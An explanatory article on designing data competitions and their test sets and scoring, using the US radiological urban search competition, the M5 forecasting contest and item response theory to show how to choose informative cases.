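# How to design a data competition so that its test data and scoring pick out the solutions the host wants

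## How a data competition works and how its ranking can mislead

In a data competition, an organisation, called the host, publishes a problem and data, invites people to solve the problem, and ranks their answers by a formula fixed in advance. An entrant is a person, team or AI agent that takes part, and an entry is one set of answers, or one program, that an entrant sends in. Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, add that the teams work independently, at the same time and against a deadline.

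Perhaps the first contest of this kind began in June 1696, according to Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*. The mathematician Johann Bernoulli invited others to find the curve down which a bead slides from one point to another in the least time, a problem he had already solved. A modern descendant is CASP, where the AI system AlphaFold demonstrated its accuracy. Every two years since 1994, its organisers have asked entrants to predict the shapes of proteins that only the organisers know. Most hosts now run their contests on a commercial or academic website. Of 367 AI contests in 2023 with real prize money or a link to a conference, 317 ran on such a platform, according to Ustyuzhanin and Carlens (2024), in *Competition platforms*. The largest platform is Kaggle, which Google owns.

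### The parts of a competition

Entrants start with a training set of cases and their correct answers. Each case is a single item that an entry must give an answer for, such as a medical scan or a day's sales of one product. The test set contains more cases, but the host withholds their answers. Entrants use the training set to build a method, run it on the test set and submit the results. The host's scoring formula turns each entrant's results into one number, the score, and the leaderboard ranks entrants by score while the competition is running.

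Because entrants can usually submit many times, the host divides the test set again, into a public test set and a private one. *How to Host a Data Competition* (Anderson-Cook, Myers and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual arrangement, in which entrants do not know which test cases belong to which part. The leaderboard shows only scores on the public test set. Scores on the private test set stay hidden until the deadline, and they alone decide the winner. Someone who submits a hundred versions and keeps whatever raises the public score will end up with a method partly fitted to the quirks of the public test cases. This is called leaderboard overfitting, and the host uses the private test set to guard against it.

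Bönisch and Losaria (2025), in *Kaggle Chronicles*, measured how far public and private scores diverge. For each Kaggle competition, they divided every entrant's change in score from public to private by the distance between the best and worst public scores, then averaged the results. The overall figure was about 5–10%. That is a modest error in estimating how good an entry is, but it is easily enough to reorder leaders who are within a percent or two of one another.

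Some hosts ask for the program instead of the answers, and run it themselves. Entrants then never see the test cases, and the host can limit the computing power that an entry uses.

The host has to define the score before the first entry arrives and, as Anderson-Cook and colleagues point out, cannot revise it after seeing what entrants do. They also warn that a single score computed over many different cases can hide the entry that is best at the sub-problem the host cares about.

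### Why hosts use competitions, and how they differ from benchmarks

A researcher who invents a method normally also picks the data and the measure used to judge it. Even without meaning to, the researcher may pick ones that make the method look better than it is. Stolovitzky and colleagues call this bias the "self-assessment trap". A competition takes both choices away from the inventor. It also puts many people to work on one problem at once, which is quicker than waiting for them to publish in turn.

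A benchmark, a standing test that anyone can run at any time, also offers a fair comparison, but it has no deadline. Researchers may measure new methods against the same test cases for years, whereas a competition gives all entrants unseen cases at the same time and then closes. Sculley and colleagues, all current or former Kaggle staff, argue that this matters a great deal for large language models, which train on so much text that the test may already be in it. Every major language model they had tried could produce detailed information about standard Kaggle test sets. For older kinds of model, which learn only from the training data supplied, they report with some surprise that reuse did little harm. Image classifiers ranked in nearly the same order on newly collected pictures as on ImageNet, a benchmark that researchers had reused for years. A deadline is therefore most useful when the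 host cannot know what data an entrant's model was trained on.

### The radiological search competition

A competition that the United States government ran twice illustrates these parts. The government sends teams with radiation detectors to events such as the Super Bowl and presidential inaugurations to look for illicit nuclear material. While the detector moves, software has to decide whether a signal should be investigated further. This is hard in a city because granite, brick and concrete each give off different background radiation, and a passerby treated with a medical isotope emits radiation too. If the software raises too many false alarms, operators stop taking its alarms seriously.

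The National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy, sponsored the competition. Los Alamos National Laboratory led the design, Oak Ridge National Laboratory simulated the data, and Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) built the website. In an account from Berkeley Lab (2018), the physicist Tenzing Joshi, one of the entrants, said that covering the country with better sensors would cost too much, so the improvement has to come from software that gets more out of weak data. Joshi also thought the format suited the laboratories, since they could show how well their programs worked without giving up control of them.

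Each case in this competition is a "run", in which a simulated detector moves down a simulated street at a constant speed between 1 and 13.4 metres per second, one metre above the ground. The street has no parked cars, pedestrians or traffic lights. The designers based it on Knoxville, Tennessee, and assembled it from seven interchangeable blocks, with 15 places where a source might be (Ghawaly, Nicholson and colleagues, 2020, *Data for training and testing radiation detection algorithms in an urban environment*). The data for a run are a long list of gamma rays, with the time since the previous one and the energy each left in the detector.

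From that list an entry must work out three things:

- whether a radioactive source is present, beyond the natural background;
- if so, which of six types it is: highly enriched uranium, weapons-grade plutonium, iodine-131, cobalt-60, technetium-99m, or technetium-99m together with enriched uranium;
- where it lies, which the entry gives as the moment when the detector was closest to it.

Each isotope emits gamma rays at characteristic energies, so the energies make it possible to answer the second question. The detector's speed, the lane, the street layout, and the source's strength, position and shielding all vary from run to run. Such properties, which differ between cases and may make them easier or harder, are called factors. Entrants knew that these factors varied, but the data did not include the detector's speed or the street layout for any run.

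The 2018 round was open only to people at United States government laboratories or affiliated with them. Anderson-Cook and colleagues, several of whom worked at Los Alamos, report 16 teams and nearly 1,000 entries between February and May. Berkeley Lab counted 25 teams and 1,024 entries; its higher team count might include teams that signed up but never submitted anything. Only 285 entries had arrived by the middle of April, so roughly seven in ten came in the last month. The hosts kept the compressed training and test data together under 10 GB so that people with ordinary computers could take part. Each run took up between 160 kB and 7.3 MB, so this limit restricted how many runs the hosts could include.

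The public round, Topcoder's *Detecting Radiological Threats in Urban Areas* (2019), ran from 8 March to 19 April on a commercial site for programming contests. It offered $100,000 in prizes across ten places, including $25,000 for the winner, and its stated aim was to reach "a broader community". Anyone who had downloaded the 2018 data was ineligible. The two rounds divided their data differently and used different scoring. Runs with no source counted for less than other runs in 2018 and for more in 2019.

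The 2019 data have since become a standing benchmark. Ghawaly and colleagues describe a public download that includes the answer key to the test set, so a high score on the test set today is weaker evidence than the same score was in April 2019.

### One entry, from submission to final rank

Michael Porter and Alphonse Akakpo of the University of Virginia entered the 2019 round and finished among the leaders. *Detecting, identifying, and localizing radiological material in urban environments using scan statistics* (Porter and Akakpo, 2020) describes their method. They had 9,700 training runs, 4,900 with no source and 800 with each of the six source types. They used these runs and the hosts' energy profiles to estimate how much more likely each gamma-ray energy was with a given source present than with the background alone. For a new run, the program adds up this evidence over a window of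 about a second, ignoring any gamma ray whose energy suggests background alone. It slides the window along the whole run and repeats this for every type of source, with and without shielding. The totals are adjusted to make the types comparable. If the highest one passes a threshold, the program reports a source and gives the type and moment that produced that total as its other two answers.

Setting the threshold is a matter of judgement. At one arbitrarily chosen threshold, the program raised 23 false alarms on 4,000 labelled runs without a source and missed 388 of the 4,800 sources. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but more misses.

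To enter a method like this, an entrant runs it over the test set and writes one line per run. The line "100004,1,65.58" means that run 100004 contains source type 1, enriched uranium, and that the detector was closest to it 65.58 seconds after the start. The platform doesn't score a file that contains a blank or an impossible value. Otherwise it computes a score on about 42% of the test runs and updates the leaderboard. The entrant sees the score, perhaps shifts the threshold, and tries again. Only the first 300 entries could count towards a prize.

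After the deadline, Topcoder scored each entrant's last eligible entry on the remaining 58% of runs to set the final order. The top ten entrants then had seven days to hand over a written explanation of their method and a working copy of their program, which had to reproduce the submitted answers. Hosts differ on which entry counts. A DrivenData user, kuddai, asked about this in *Submission, which submission do you take as a final score* and learned that the platform ranks entrants by the best private score among all their entries, which gives people a reason to submit more.

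Joshi's team from Berkeley Lab won in 2018 after submitting about 204 entries, the last one in the final 20 minutes of the competition. Joshi recalled "a pretty healthy lead on the public scoreboard". On the private runs, the team beat one from Los Alamos by 1.3 points.

### Two ways a ranking can mislead

All of this machinery can work as intended and still leave the host with a ranking of little use.

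Test cases may fail to separate the entries because nearly all entries get them right or nearly all get them wrong. Suppose a host tests entries on 1,000 runs, each with a source somewhere along the street. In 900 of them the source is strong and the detector moves slowly, and every entry finds it. In another 80 the source is so faint and the detector so fast that no entry does. On the remaining 20 runs, entry A gets 12 right (60%) and entry B gets 9 (45%), but the leaderboard shows 91.2% and 90.9%, which makes them look like two excellent programs that nearly tied. A may be much better than B or may have been lucky, and 20 runs are too few to tell. The other 980 runs took up most of the test data and had no effect on the order.

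Something similar happened on Kaggle in late 2021, in a competition to predict a genetic marker of brain tumours from MRI scans. Only about 310 samples were available, and Bönisch and Losaria found the scores nearly indistinguishable from those of random entries, but the competition still ranked one entry first. Bernoulli's problem had the opposite flaw. All five solutions he received were correct, so marking them right or wrong could not have picked out Jakob Bernoulli's, which used methods that later opened the way to the calculus of variations.

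The other failure is a score that ranks entries by something other than the capability the host wants. Suppose 10 of 100 runs contain a source, and the score is the percentage of runs on which an entry correctly says whether a source is present. Entry C answers "no source" every time and scores 90. Entry D finds 9 of the 10 sources but raises a false alarm on 12 of the 90 empty runs, so it scores 87. C wins even though it cannot detect a source. It would also win with 100,000 runs in the same proportions, and the host would be more confident in the result.

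This failure can also happen with a sensible formula. If the simulation happened to produce slightly larger files whenever a source was present, an entry could detect every source by checking file sizes and rank first. A pattern like this, which lets an entry raise its score without the intended capability, is called a shortcut.

A score that measures the wrong thing is harder to notice than test cases that are too easy or too hard. When the cases are too easy or too hard, the scores bunch together near the top or bottom of the scale, and the host can see this on the leaderboard. A score that measures the wrong thing can still produce a well-spread, stable ranking, and the host will recognise the mistake only if they decided beforehand what a good entry should be able to do.

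## Defining the capability and the range of cases to cover

The designers of the radiological search wanted software that could find a radioactive source on any American city street. That goal is too vague to build a test set from, because it leaves open how fast the detector moves, how well hidden the source may be, and how many false alarms the searchers will put up with. *Improved Learning from Data Competitions through Strategic Design* (Anderson-Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2019) lists six design steps and puts a precise definition of the problem first, before any decision about data or scoring.

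### Writing down what a good entry must do

The statement can begin with the answer an entry has to give. In a sales-forecasting competition, the host could ask for a single figure, a range with probabilities attached, or the decision that depends on the forecast, such as how much spare stock to hold. In *The future of forecasting competitions*, Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) treat this choice as part of the host's first decision, and they prefer that hosts ask for uncertainty as well as a single figure. A shop that mainly worries about running out of stock learns little from a contest to predict average sales. The radiological search asked for three answers, and Anderson-Cook and colleagues chose their runs mainly with the type of source in mind because they considered it the most important.

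Tolerated errors are harder to specify. Ghawaly and colleagues say that missing a real source could be catastrophic, that false alarms take up valuable time, and that the right balance depends on the mission. The host still has to choose a number. For example, in *RADAI*, a later and larger set of simulated street data, Ghawaly, Archer and colleagues (2026) adjusted the strength of their sources, aiming for existing programs to find about half of them while raising one false alarm every eight hours.

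A standard like that changes how good a result looks. The winner of the 2018 round correctly reported no source in 93.2% of the runs that had none, so it raised a false alarm on about one empty run in 15. If a run lasts two minutes, that is a false alarm every half hour, 16 times as many as a standard of one in eight hours allows. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 2018 hosts never set that standard and deliberately chose difficult runs. But an entrant who had known the standard from the start would probably have built a more cautious program.

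The host should also say what the result is for. *A Framework for Challenge Design* (2019), a paper led by Adriënne Mendrik on medical-image competitions, distinguishes a "deployment challenge", meant to find an algorithm that solves a particular problem, from an "insight challenge", meant to learn what class of algorithms might work on a class of problems. Exploratory data are good enough for an insight challenge, but problems arise when the design does not match the aim, for instance when a hospital installs the winner of a small exploratory contest. Makridakis and colleagues add that hosts should write down their hypotheses as well as their objectives before the start, as psychologists do when they pre-register a study. Otherwise a host can easily look at the results and decide that they answer the original question.

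For the street search, the host could define the capability like this: "The program must report whether any of six listed sources is present outdoors, which one it is, and when the detector passed it. It must do this using the gamma rays recorded by one standard detector driven at 1 to 13.4 metres per second along a city street that is new to the program. It may raise no more than one false alarm in eight hours of driving." The false-alarm limit comes from RADAI, and the rest is based on the competition's data.

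### Turning the statement into factors

Almost every phrase in such a statement points to a factor. Anderson-Cook and colleagues describe the usual procedure, in which subject experts list every factor they can think of, keep the ones they believe matter most, set a range for each, and rule out combinations that make no sense. The street simulator needed values for more than 100 parameters per run, which the designers sorted into properties of the background, the source and the detector's movement. A strong source behind lead can be as hard to find as a weak one in the open, so with the experts' help the designers also merged the source's location, strength and shielding into one signal-to-noise ratio, which measures how far the source stands out from the background.

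| Part of the aim | Factors | Values in the street data | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| From a moving vehicle | Speed, lane, direction | Constant speed of 1 to 13.4 m/s; four lanes; both directions | Stops, changes of speed, the search vehicle itself |
| On any city street | Layout | Seven blocks in eight different orders | Bridges, tunnels, parked cars, pedestrians |
| Despite natural radiation | Radioactivity of each building material | Different levels from run to run | Rain, cosmic rays |
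| Find a source | Type, place, strength, shielding | Six types; 15 outdoor places; bare or behind 1 cm of lead | Sources inside buildings |

The omissions in the right-hand column deserve as much thought as the entries in the other columns. Some follow from the physics. The walls of a large building, for example, block so much radiation that a search from the road has little chance of finding a source inside. Other omissions simplify the problem, and a program that does well on data without parked cars may do worse when cars are present.

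Experts can misjudge which factors matter. Those who advised on the street search expected sources to be harder to detect from a lane farther away, but the lane rarely made a significant difference to whether the leading entries detected or identified a source. This mistake did little harm, because the hosts had varied the lane and could see that it hardly mattered. Wrongly leaving a factor out would have been worse, because they could not have discovered the error from the results.

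RADAI illustrates how designers exclude combinations. It has ten kinds of city block, and each simulation uses three neighbouring blocks, which makes 1,000 possible combinations. The designers allowed only five kinds of block to follow any given one, which cut the number to 250. For example, a tunnel can lead onto the bridge, but not the other way round. The program also checks that the vehicle has room to brake before a stop. In published measurements, brick with a lot of uranium nearly always has a lot of thorium too (the correlation is 0.94), so the designers sampled the two levels together. Sampling them separately would have produced many bricks unlike any real ones.

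The limit on neighbouring blocks was meant to keep the streets realistic and to save computer time. A host would do well to record which reason applies to each exclusion, because a combination that takes too long to simulate can still occur in the field.

### Collecting more cases than the competition needs

Once the host knows the factors and ranges, Anderson-Cook and colleagues advise against simply releasing whatever data are at hand. If the data come from one region or a short period, entrants may end up solving a narrower or different problem from the one the host meant. If the event of interest is rare, it will also be absent from most cases in a raw data set.

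They recommend starting with a superset, a pool of candidate cases much larger than the competition will use, and selecting from it. In the radiological search, the superset was ten times the size of the final data, so the hosts could favour runs of useful difficulty, deliberately give the training and test sets different conditions, and still have enough runs.

Making ten times as many cases can take much less than ten times the work. For the street data, most of the work came before the hosts generated a single run. Simulating how gamma rays travel through the streets took about 94,400 processor-hours. Nicholson, Peplow and colleagues (2020), in *Generation of Synthetic Data for a Radiation Detection Algorithm Competition*, explain that they simulated the main background isotopes separately so that they could later mix them in any proportion without repeating the simulation. After that,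 making another run mostly meant choosing a path and a mixture and drawing gamma rays at random. A host who needs ten times as many labelled medical scans can't save work this way.

The RADAI designers had already generated a large collection of drives, so the backgrounds were fixed, but they could still choose which source to add and how strong to make it. For each place where a source might go, they measured how much the background varied in the six seconds around the moment of passing it. They then listed ideal cases spread across the types and strengths of source, the kinds of block and the amounts of background variation. For each ideal case, they found the closest match in the collection and put the source there. A hospital with a large archive of scans could use the same method, except that it could not add the disease to a scan.

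### The simulator that had only one street

The host can also look through a superset before anyone else does. The radiological search competition might have gone badly wrong without this step.

In June 2017, Peplow, Swinney and colleagues described the model that Oak Ridge was preparing for the competition in *Initial Modeling of Urban Search Measurements*. It was a 796-metre street loosely based on Gay Street in Knoxville, with 56 hollow buildings, 48 of them brick. In the first version of the simulator, the vehicle always drove the same way along the same stretch. When Anderson-Cook and colleagues examined an initial superset, they found the runs very similar. The data in effect tested whether competitors could detect a source on that particular street.

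An entrant could have averaged the training runs to map the normal radiation at every point on the street, then reported a source wherever a new run departed from the map. That program might have won comfortably but been useless on another street.

Oak Ridge rebuilt the simulator so that the seven blocks were interchangeable, and the team arranged them in eight different orders. They joined the end of each street to its beginning, so a run could start anywhere and continue past the end. They also varied the starting and finishing points and the radioactivity of the materials, so the same granite building could look quite different from one run to the next.

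Anderson-Cook and colleagues think the entries "may have been substantially" better as a result, but nobody ran the competition both ways, so this is a sensible guess. The rebuilt version still fell well short of covering the full range of American streets, since all eight layouts used the same seven blocks from one city. RADAI later added a bridge, a park and a tunnel, along with pedestrians, parked minivans and telephone poles. Its drives follow long random sequences of blocks, though seven of its ten blocks still come from Gay Street.

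### Simulated or measured data

Measured data might have avoided the Gay Street problem, because driving a detector around several cities would have produced variety without anyone planning it. But according to Ghawaly and colleagues in *RADAI*, field measurements are slow and expensive, detectors drift, and large parts of the range of conditions will probably never be covered. Often nobody knows the true answer for a measured case, and safety rules limit where anyone can leave a radioactive source. *Validation of simulated training sets using a convolutional neural network* notes that most work on identifying isotopes with neural networks relies on laboratory or simulated data, because large test sets from realistic surroundings are hard to make.

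In a simulation, the host knows every answer and can set every factor, but the simulation contains only what its builders thought to include.

The simplest way to fill gaps in measured data is to measure the missing conditions, which Anderson-Cook and colleagues think is worth the money. If that is impossible, the host can combine measured and simulated data. *Identifying anomalous nuclear radioactive sources using Poisson kriging and mobile sensor networks* describes a project that recorded real background radiation with a pocket-sized detector and simulated the sources. This preserves the irregularities of the background, but the simulation won't show how nearby buildings scatter or block radiation from the sources unless someone models the buildings too.

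Resampling takes even less work. *Synthesis of Radiation Counts for Networks of Detectors* describes how to generate new counts by drawing repeatedly from measurements made in government tests. This yields more data, but only for conditions that somebody has already measured. If none of these methods will fill a gap, the host should narrow the written statement to exclude the missing cases.

### Checking the simulation in a mock town

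The Oak Ridge team tested its methods in a mock town that the military uses for training at Fort Indiantown Gap in Pennsylvania. The town has a dozen buildings and no traffic, so researchers could leave detectors in place for long periods. They measured the natural radioactivity of the soil, asphalt, concrete and other materials and entered those values into a simulation of the town. They then compared the simulation's predictions with readings from detectors of the same type as in the competition, with and without a small caesium-137 source nearby.

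In the 2017 comparison, the simulated background matched the measured background well overall. The simulation predicted too much radiation at the energy typical of potassium-40 and too little below 300 keV, where much of the radiation reaching the detector has scattered off air. For three of the four source positions, the measurements fell between the predictions for two detector orientations, and for the fourth they fell below both. Revised potassium measurements later lowered the figure for brick by 20–45% and nearly tripled the one for gravel.

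*Monte Carlo Simulation of Background and Source Measurements* (Peplow, Davidson and colleagues, 2021) repeated the exercise with newer software and two models of the town. One included details such as kerbs, windows and doors, and the other was plainer and built largely from laser scans. Both matched the measurements well, except for some differences at the potassium peak and at low energies. The two models agreed with each other much more closely than either did with the measurements, so a lack of architectural detail was probably not the main cause of those differences.

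These checks are good evidence that the physics is right, but weaker evidence about the competition's streets, because the detectors in the comparisons stood still and caesium-137 was not one of the six sources that entrants had to find. The error at low energies also matters, because enriched uranium and technetium-99m both emit their most characteristic gamma rays below 200 keV. An entry tuned closely to the simulated background at those energies might do worse in a real street.

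### Should the test cases match real-world proportions?

Even a perfect simulator leaves the host to decide how many cases of each kind to include. One view is that the test set should contain them in the same proportions as in the real world, so that an entry's score predicts how well it will do in use. Forecasters have argued about this for decades over the M competitions, which Spyros Makridakis began in the early 1980s. In the fifth, M5, held in 2020, entrants forecast 30,490 series of daily sales, each for one product in one of ten Walmart stores. Critics doubted that the results would hold for other businesses. Makridakis and colleagues concede that the results would not necessarily apply to a grocer in China, or even to another American grocer in 2021. They also report that the forecaster Rob Hyndman asked for hosts to define the population from which they draw their data, so that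 readers can judge how far the findings extend.

Theodorou, Wang and colleagues, including Makridakis, tested the criticism in *Exploring the representativeness of the M5 competition data* (2021). They compared the Walmart series with those of a grocery chain in Ecuador and a supermarket chain in Greece. They described each series by 42 measures, such as its trend and irregularity, and plotted all the series with similar ones close together. The Walmart series spread over the whole area that the three retailers occupied, and the team concluded that the differences were small.

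Their own figures partly support the critics, though. About 73% of the Walmart series were "intermittent", with many days without a sale but fairly steady amounts when sales did happen, compared with 30% in Greece and 25% in Ecuador. The team also favoured measures that distinguished Walmart's stores and products from one another, so it could have missed a property that is uniform within Walmart but different elsewhere.

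Both sides can be right, because M5 seems to contain nearly every kind of series that the other two grocers have, but in very different proportions. Missing kinds of case are the more serious problem, and the remedy is to draw on more sources. VN1, a 2024 forecasting contest, did this by using sales from 46 retailers, according to *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025). Mismatched proportions are easier to deal with, and sometimes the host should want them.

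In the radiological search, for example, suppose that one real run in 1,000 contains a source. A realistic test set of 10,000 runs would then have about ten sources across six types, too few to tell which entry was better at finding plutonium. Anderson-Cook and colleagues therefore included far more runs with sources than a real search would encounter, and saw no need for realism in this respect. The RADAI designers instead kept sources relatively rare in hour-long drives, partly to measure false alarms over long periods. Their test set has 300 hours of driving, enough for about 37 false alarms at a rate of one every eight hours.

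### Recovering a real-world estimate

A host who over-samples rare cases can correct for it afterwards by reweighting. The host works out each entry's success rate separately for each kind of case, multiplies it by that kind's share in the real world, and adds up the results:

estimated real-world rate = sum over all kinds of case of (real-world share × success rate on the test cases of that kind)

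The 2018 winner detected 74.7% of sources and cleared 93.2% of empty runs. In a test set with equal numbers of each, about 92% of its alarms would be genuine. In 100,000 real runs, of which 100 contained a source, the program would find about 75 of the sources and raise about 6,800 false alarms, so only 1.1% of its alarms would be genuine. A search team would view these two results very differently, even though the program's success rates are the same in both.

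Reweighting can also change who wins. Take two imaginary forecasting methods and the shares that Theodorou and colleagues report:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Average error on intermittent series | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Average error on all other series | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Average error with Walmart's mix | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Average error with the Ecuadorian chain's mix | 0.95 | 0.83 |

Lower error is better, so Walmart should choose A and the Ecuadorian chain should choose B. As long as the host publishes results for each kind of series, neither has to run a new competition to find this out.

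The real-world shares may be unknown, as they are for illicit nuclear material. The host can then repeat the calculation for several plausible values and see whether the ranking changes. The test cases of each kind also need to resemble real cases of that kind. The 2018 hosts favoured difficult runs, so 74.7% does not estimate the share of sources the program would find in a real city. To estimate that, they would also have to reweight by speed, shielding and signal strength. If a kind of case is common in the real world but the test set has only a few examples, those few will largely determine the result, which makes it more subject to chance. If the test set has no examples of that kind, the host has no success rate to weight.

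## Choosing cases that separate strong entries from weak ones

A pool of candidate cases can cover all the right conditions and still contain many cases that every entry gets right or every entry gets wrong. These cases cannot change the ranking.

Cases on which every entry gets the same result are common. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, gave 114 AI models 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. They had to set aside 1,685 questions, or 8%, because all the models that generate text gave the same answer. In *FuzzingBrain-Bench V1* (2026), a test of how well AI models find bugs in open-source software, no model solved 13 of the 77 challenges. The best model solved 60 of the other 64, and other models solved the remaining four.

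Cases between these extremes also differ in how much they help, and exam designers have a formula for measuring this.

### Difficulty and discrimination

The formula is called an item response model. It gives the chance p that a particular entry answers a particular case correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the entry, b is the difficulty of the case, and a is the case's discrimination. Ability and difficulty are both measured on the logit scale, and only the gap between them matters. An entry whose ability equals the difficulty of a case succeeds half the time. If a is 1, an entry whose ability is one unit above the difficulty succeeds 73% of the time, and an entry three units above succeeds 95% of the time.

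Discrimination, written *a*, is how sharply an entry's chance of success on a case rises with its ability. If one entry's ability is half a unit below the case's difficulty and another's is half a unit above, they succeed 27% and 73% of the time when *a* is 2. When *a* is 0.5, they succeed 44% and 56% of the time, so a right answer is only slight evidence that an entry is the stronger one.

A case is informative about ability if a small change in ability makes a large difference to the chance of success, compared with the random scatter in the answers. In this model the chance of success rises with ability at a rate of a × p(1 − p), and the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer is p(1 − p). Statisticians square the rate and divide it by the variance to get the Fisher information:

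information = [a × p(1 − p)]² / [p(1 − p)] = a² × p(1 − p)

The information is greatest when p is 0.5, where it equals a²/4, and falls towards zero as success becomes certain or impossible. At p = 0.95 it is less than a fifth of its maximum. Information rises with the square of discrimination, so a case with twice the discrimination gives as much information as four ordinary cases of the same difficulty, if the entry's ability is close to that difficulty.

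### How many cases it takes to tell two entries apart

Suppose two entries have abilities of 0 and 0.5, and every case has a discrimination of 1. The host wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a test that would wrongly report a difference between two equal entries only 5% of the time. If p₁ and p₂ are the two entries' chances of success, the number of cases needed is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

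The 7.85 comes from the 80% and 5% requirements. The answer depends heavily on how hard the cases are:

| Difficulty of the cases | Weaker entry's success | Stronger entry's success | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 43.8% | 56.2% | 250 |
| −1 | 73.1% | 81.8% | 360 |
| −2 | 88.1% | 92.4% | 730 |
| −3 | 95.3% | 97.1% | 1,760 |

A host who uses the easiest of these cases needs seven times as many as a host who uses the hardest. The information formula gives the same ratio. For an entry midway between the two being compared, each case of difficulty 0.25 carries 0.25 units of information and each case of difficulty −3 carries 0.036. The host would also need about 1,760 very hard cases, of difficulty 3.5, because the entries would succeed on only 2.9% and 4.7% of them. Doubling the discrimination of the medium-difficulty cases would cut the number needed from 250 to 62.

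These figures hold when the two entries' answers are independent. In a competition both entries answer the same cases, so a paired test can often separate them with fewer cases, but cases of medium difficulty still help most per case.

Whether a question is of middling difficulty depends on the entries. *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative* (Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical test in which a third of the questions have difficulties between 0 and 1, a third between 2 and 3, and a third between 6 and 7. A contestant called Ken has an ability of 4 and leads the table. A challenger with an ability of 5 is clearly better, but the test has no questions between 3 and 6 to show it. The challenger can't reliably overtake Ken until their ability is above 6. A test like this could still have an ordinary-looking average score.

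### The best design for a single entry

The host may also want to know how an entry's success changes as conditions change, for example how quickly it gets worse as a radioactive source becomes fainter. For a single factor x, such as the strength of the source, the usual model is

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α + βx

The left-hand side is the log-odds of success. The constant α sets the general level of performance, and β is how much difference the factor makes. A "D-optimal" design is the choice of x values that gives the most precise joint estimate of α and β.

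Suppose the host divides the runs into two equal groups. In the easier group the log-odds of success are +z, and in the harder group they are −z. If z is small, the groups are so alike that the host learns little about the effect of the factor. If z is large, nearly every answer in the easier group is right and nearly every answer in the harder group is wrong, so most runs are wasted. The joint precision rises and falls with the product

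z × p(1 − p)

where p is the chance of success in the easier group. The derivative of this product is p(1 − p) × [1 − z(2p − 1)], which is zero when z(2p − 1) = 1. The solution is z ≈ 1.543. This puts half the runs where the entry succeeds 82.4% of the time and half where it succeeds 17.6% of the time. The product there is 0.224, compared with 0.197 at z = 1 and 0.136 at z = 3.

This design has no runs at 50%, although the previous example favoured them, because the two calculations have different aims. Cases near 50% are best for finding out which of two entries is stronger when the host already knows how hard each case is. The D-optimal design is for estimating one entry's whole curve, including its steepness, which requires runs at two separate points.

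Anderson-Cook and colleagues cite the 0.176 and 0.824 result but treat it only as a guide, because the radiological search had several factors, three questions per run and many entries, and nobody knew beforehand how good the entries would be. The last problem is the most serious, because the best runs for testing an entry depend on the entry. Suppose the host picks the ideal runs for an existing program, and an entrant then submits one that is three units stronger on the logit scale. The new program would succeed about 81% of the time on the harder half of the runs, which would still be useful for measuring it, but 99% of the time on the easier half, which would be nearly worthless.

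### Working between two bounds

Anderson-Cook and colleagues recommend planning for a range of performance instead of a single guess. The range starts at what the best program can do today and ends at what the best imaginable entry might do by the deadline. Their procedure for the radiological search went roughly like this:

1. Run the best existing program on the entire superset. This gives the lower bound, since the host hopes that entrants will improve on it.
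2. Fit a logistic model of the program's success against the factors. The hosts did this separately for each of the six source types and for empty runs. They used the background level, the detector's speed and, where there was a source, its strength and shielding.
3. Ask experts where an exceptional program might still pick out a signal. This gives the upper bound. Physics sets some of the limits, because no program can find a source if hardly any of its gamma rays reach the detector.
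4. Give less weight to conditions in which the existing program would succeed more than 82.4% of the time, and to those in which even the exceptional program would succeed less than 17.6% of the time.
5. Draw most runs from the conditions in between, but keep some from everywhere else.

Suppose the existing program finds a strong, unshielded source 95% of the time when the detector moves slowly. The host needs only a few runs like that. The host also needs only a few runs with a faint, shielded source and a fast detector if the experts think no program could find more than 10% of those sources. But if the existing program finds 30% of the sources under some conditions, and the experts think 85% is possible, the host should include many runs under those conditions.

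The 82.4% and 17.6% thresholds come from the single-entry calculation, which doesn't prove that they are the best cut-offs for comparing many entries. A host who used 80% and 20% would get much the same test set.

A host has good reasons to keep some runs outside the favoured region. The hosts had chosen a range for each factor separately, so they could not be sure how the factors would combine, and they did not want to depend too heavily on the experts' upper bound. These experts had been wrong about the effect of the traffic lane. An entry might also fail in conditions where the existing program does well, and anyone planning to use the entry would want to know that. The host also needs some runs of every kind for reweighting.

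The idea of planning for several levels of performance at once came from work on experts who disagree. In *The weighted priors approach for combining expert opinions in logistic regression experiments*, Quinlan, Anderson-Cook and Myers (2017) studied how to choose which components to test when experts give very different estimates of how reliability changes with age or temperature. Quinlan and Anderson-Cook (2018) extended the method to comparing several algorithms in *Bayesian Design of Experiments for Logistic Regression to Evaluate Multiple Forensic Algorithms*. In both papers, the designs worked well over a wide range of true performance and were more robust than the alternatives.

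It is unclear how much the procedure helped in the competition itself, because Anderson-Cook and colleagues do not compare their selection with a random sample from the superset. In the 2018 test set, only 219 of the 1,847 runs with weapons-grade plutonium (12%) separated the top two teams. Both teams identified the plutonium in 930 runs, both missed it in 697, and both detected a source but named the wrong type in one. Two good programs will naturally agree on a lot, however, and many of these 1,628 runs may have separated the top two from weaker teams.

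### Evidence from tool contests and language benchmarks

Contests between fuzzers, which are programs that look for bugs by feeding large numbers of unusual inputs to other software, have the same problem. *SBFT Tool Competition 2023* (2023) reports that there was still no systematic way to choose bugs for such contests, and that a bug on which all the fuzzers perform alike is of limited value. The top two fuzzers in that competition tied on bug-finding, each finding 8 of 15 bugs in a typical trial. The organisers added test programs that they kept hidden until the final evaluation, and ended up with nine on which the fuzzers' results varied.

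A host who wants to remove uninformative cases should do it with existing tools before the competition opens. Dropping cases after seeing the entries would let the host influence who wins.

Researchers who study language benchmarks have much more data, because they can collect answers to the same questions from a hundred or more AI models. They can use these answers to estimate how hard each question is and how well it separates strong models from weak ones, without knowing what makes it hard.

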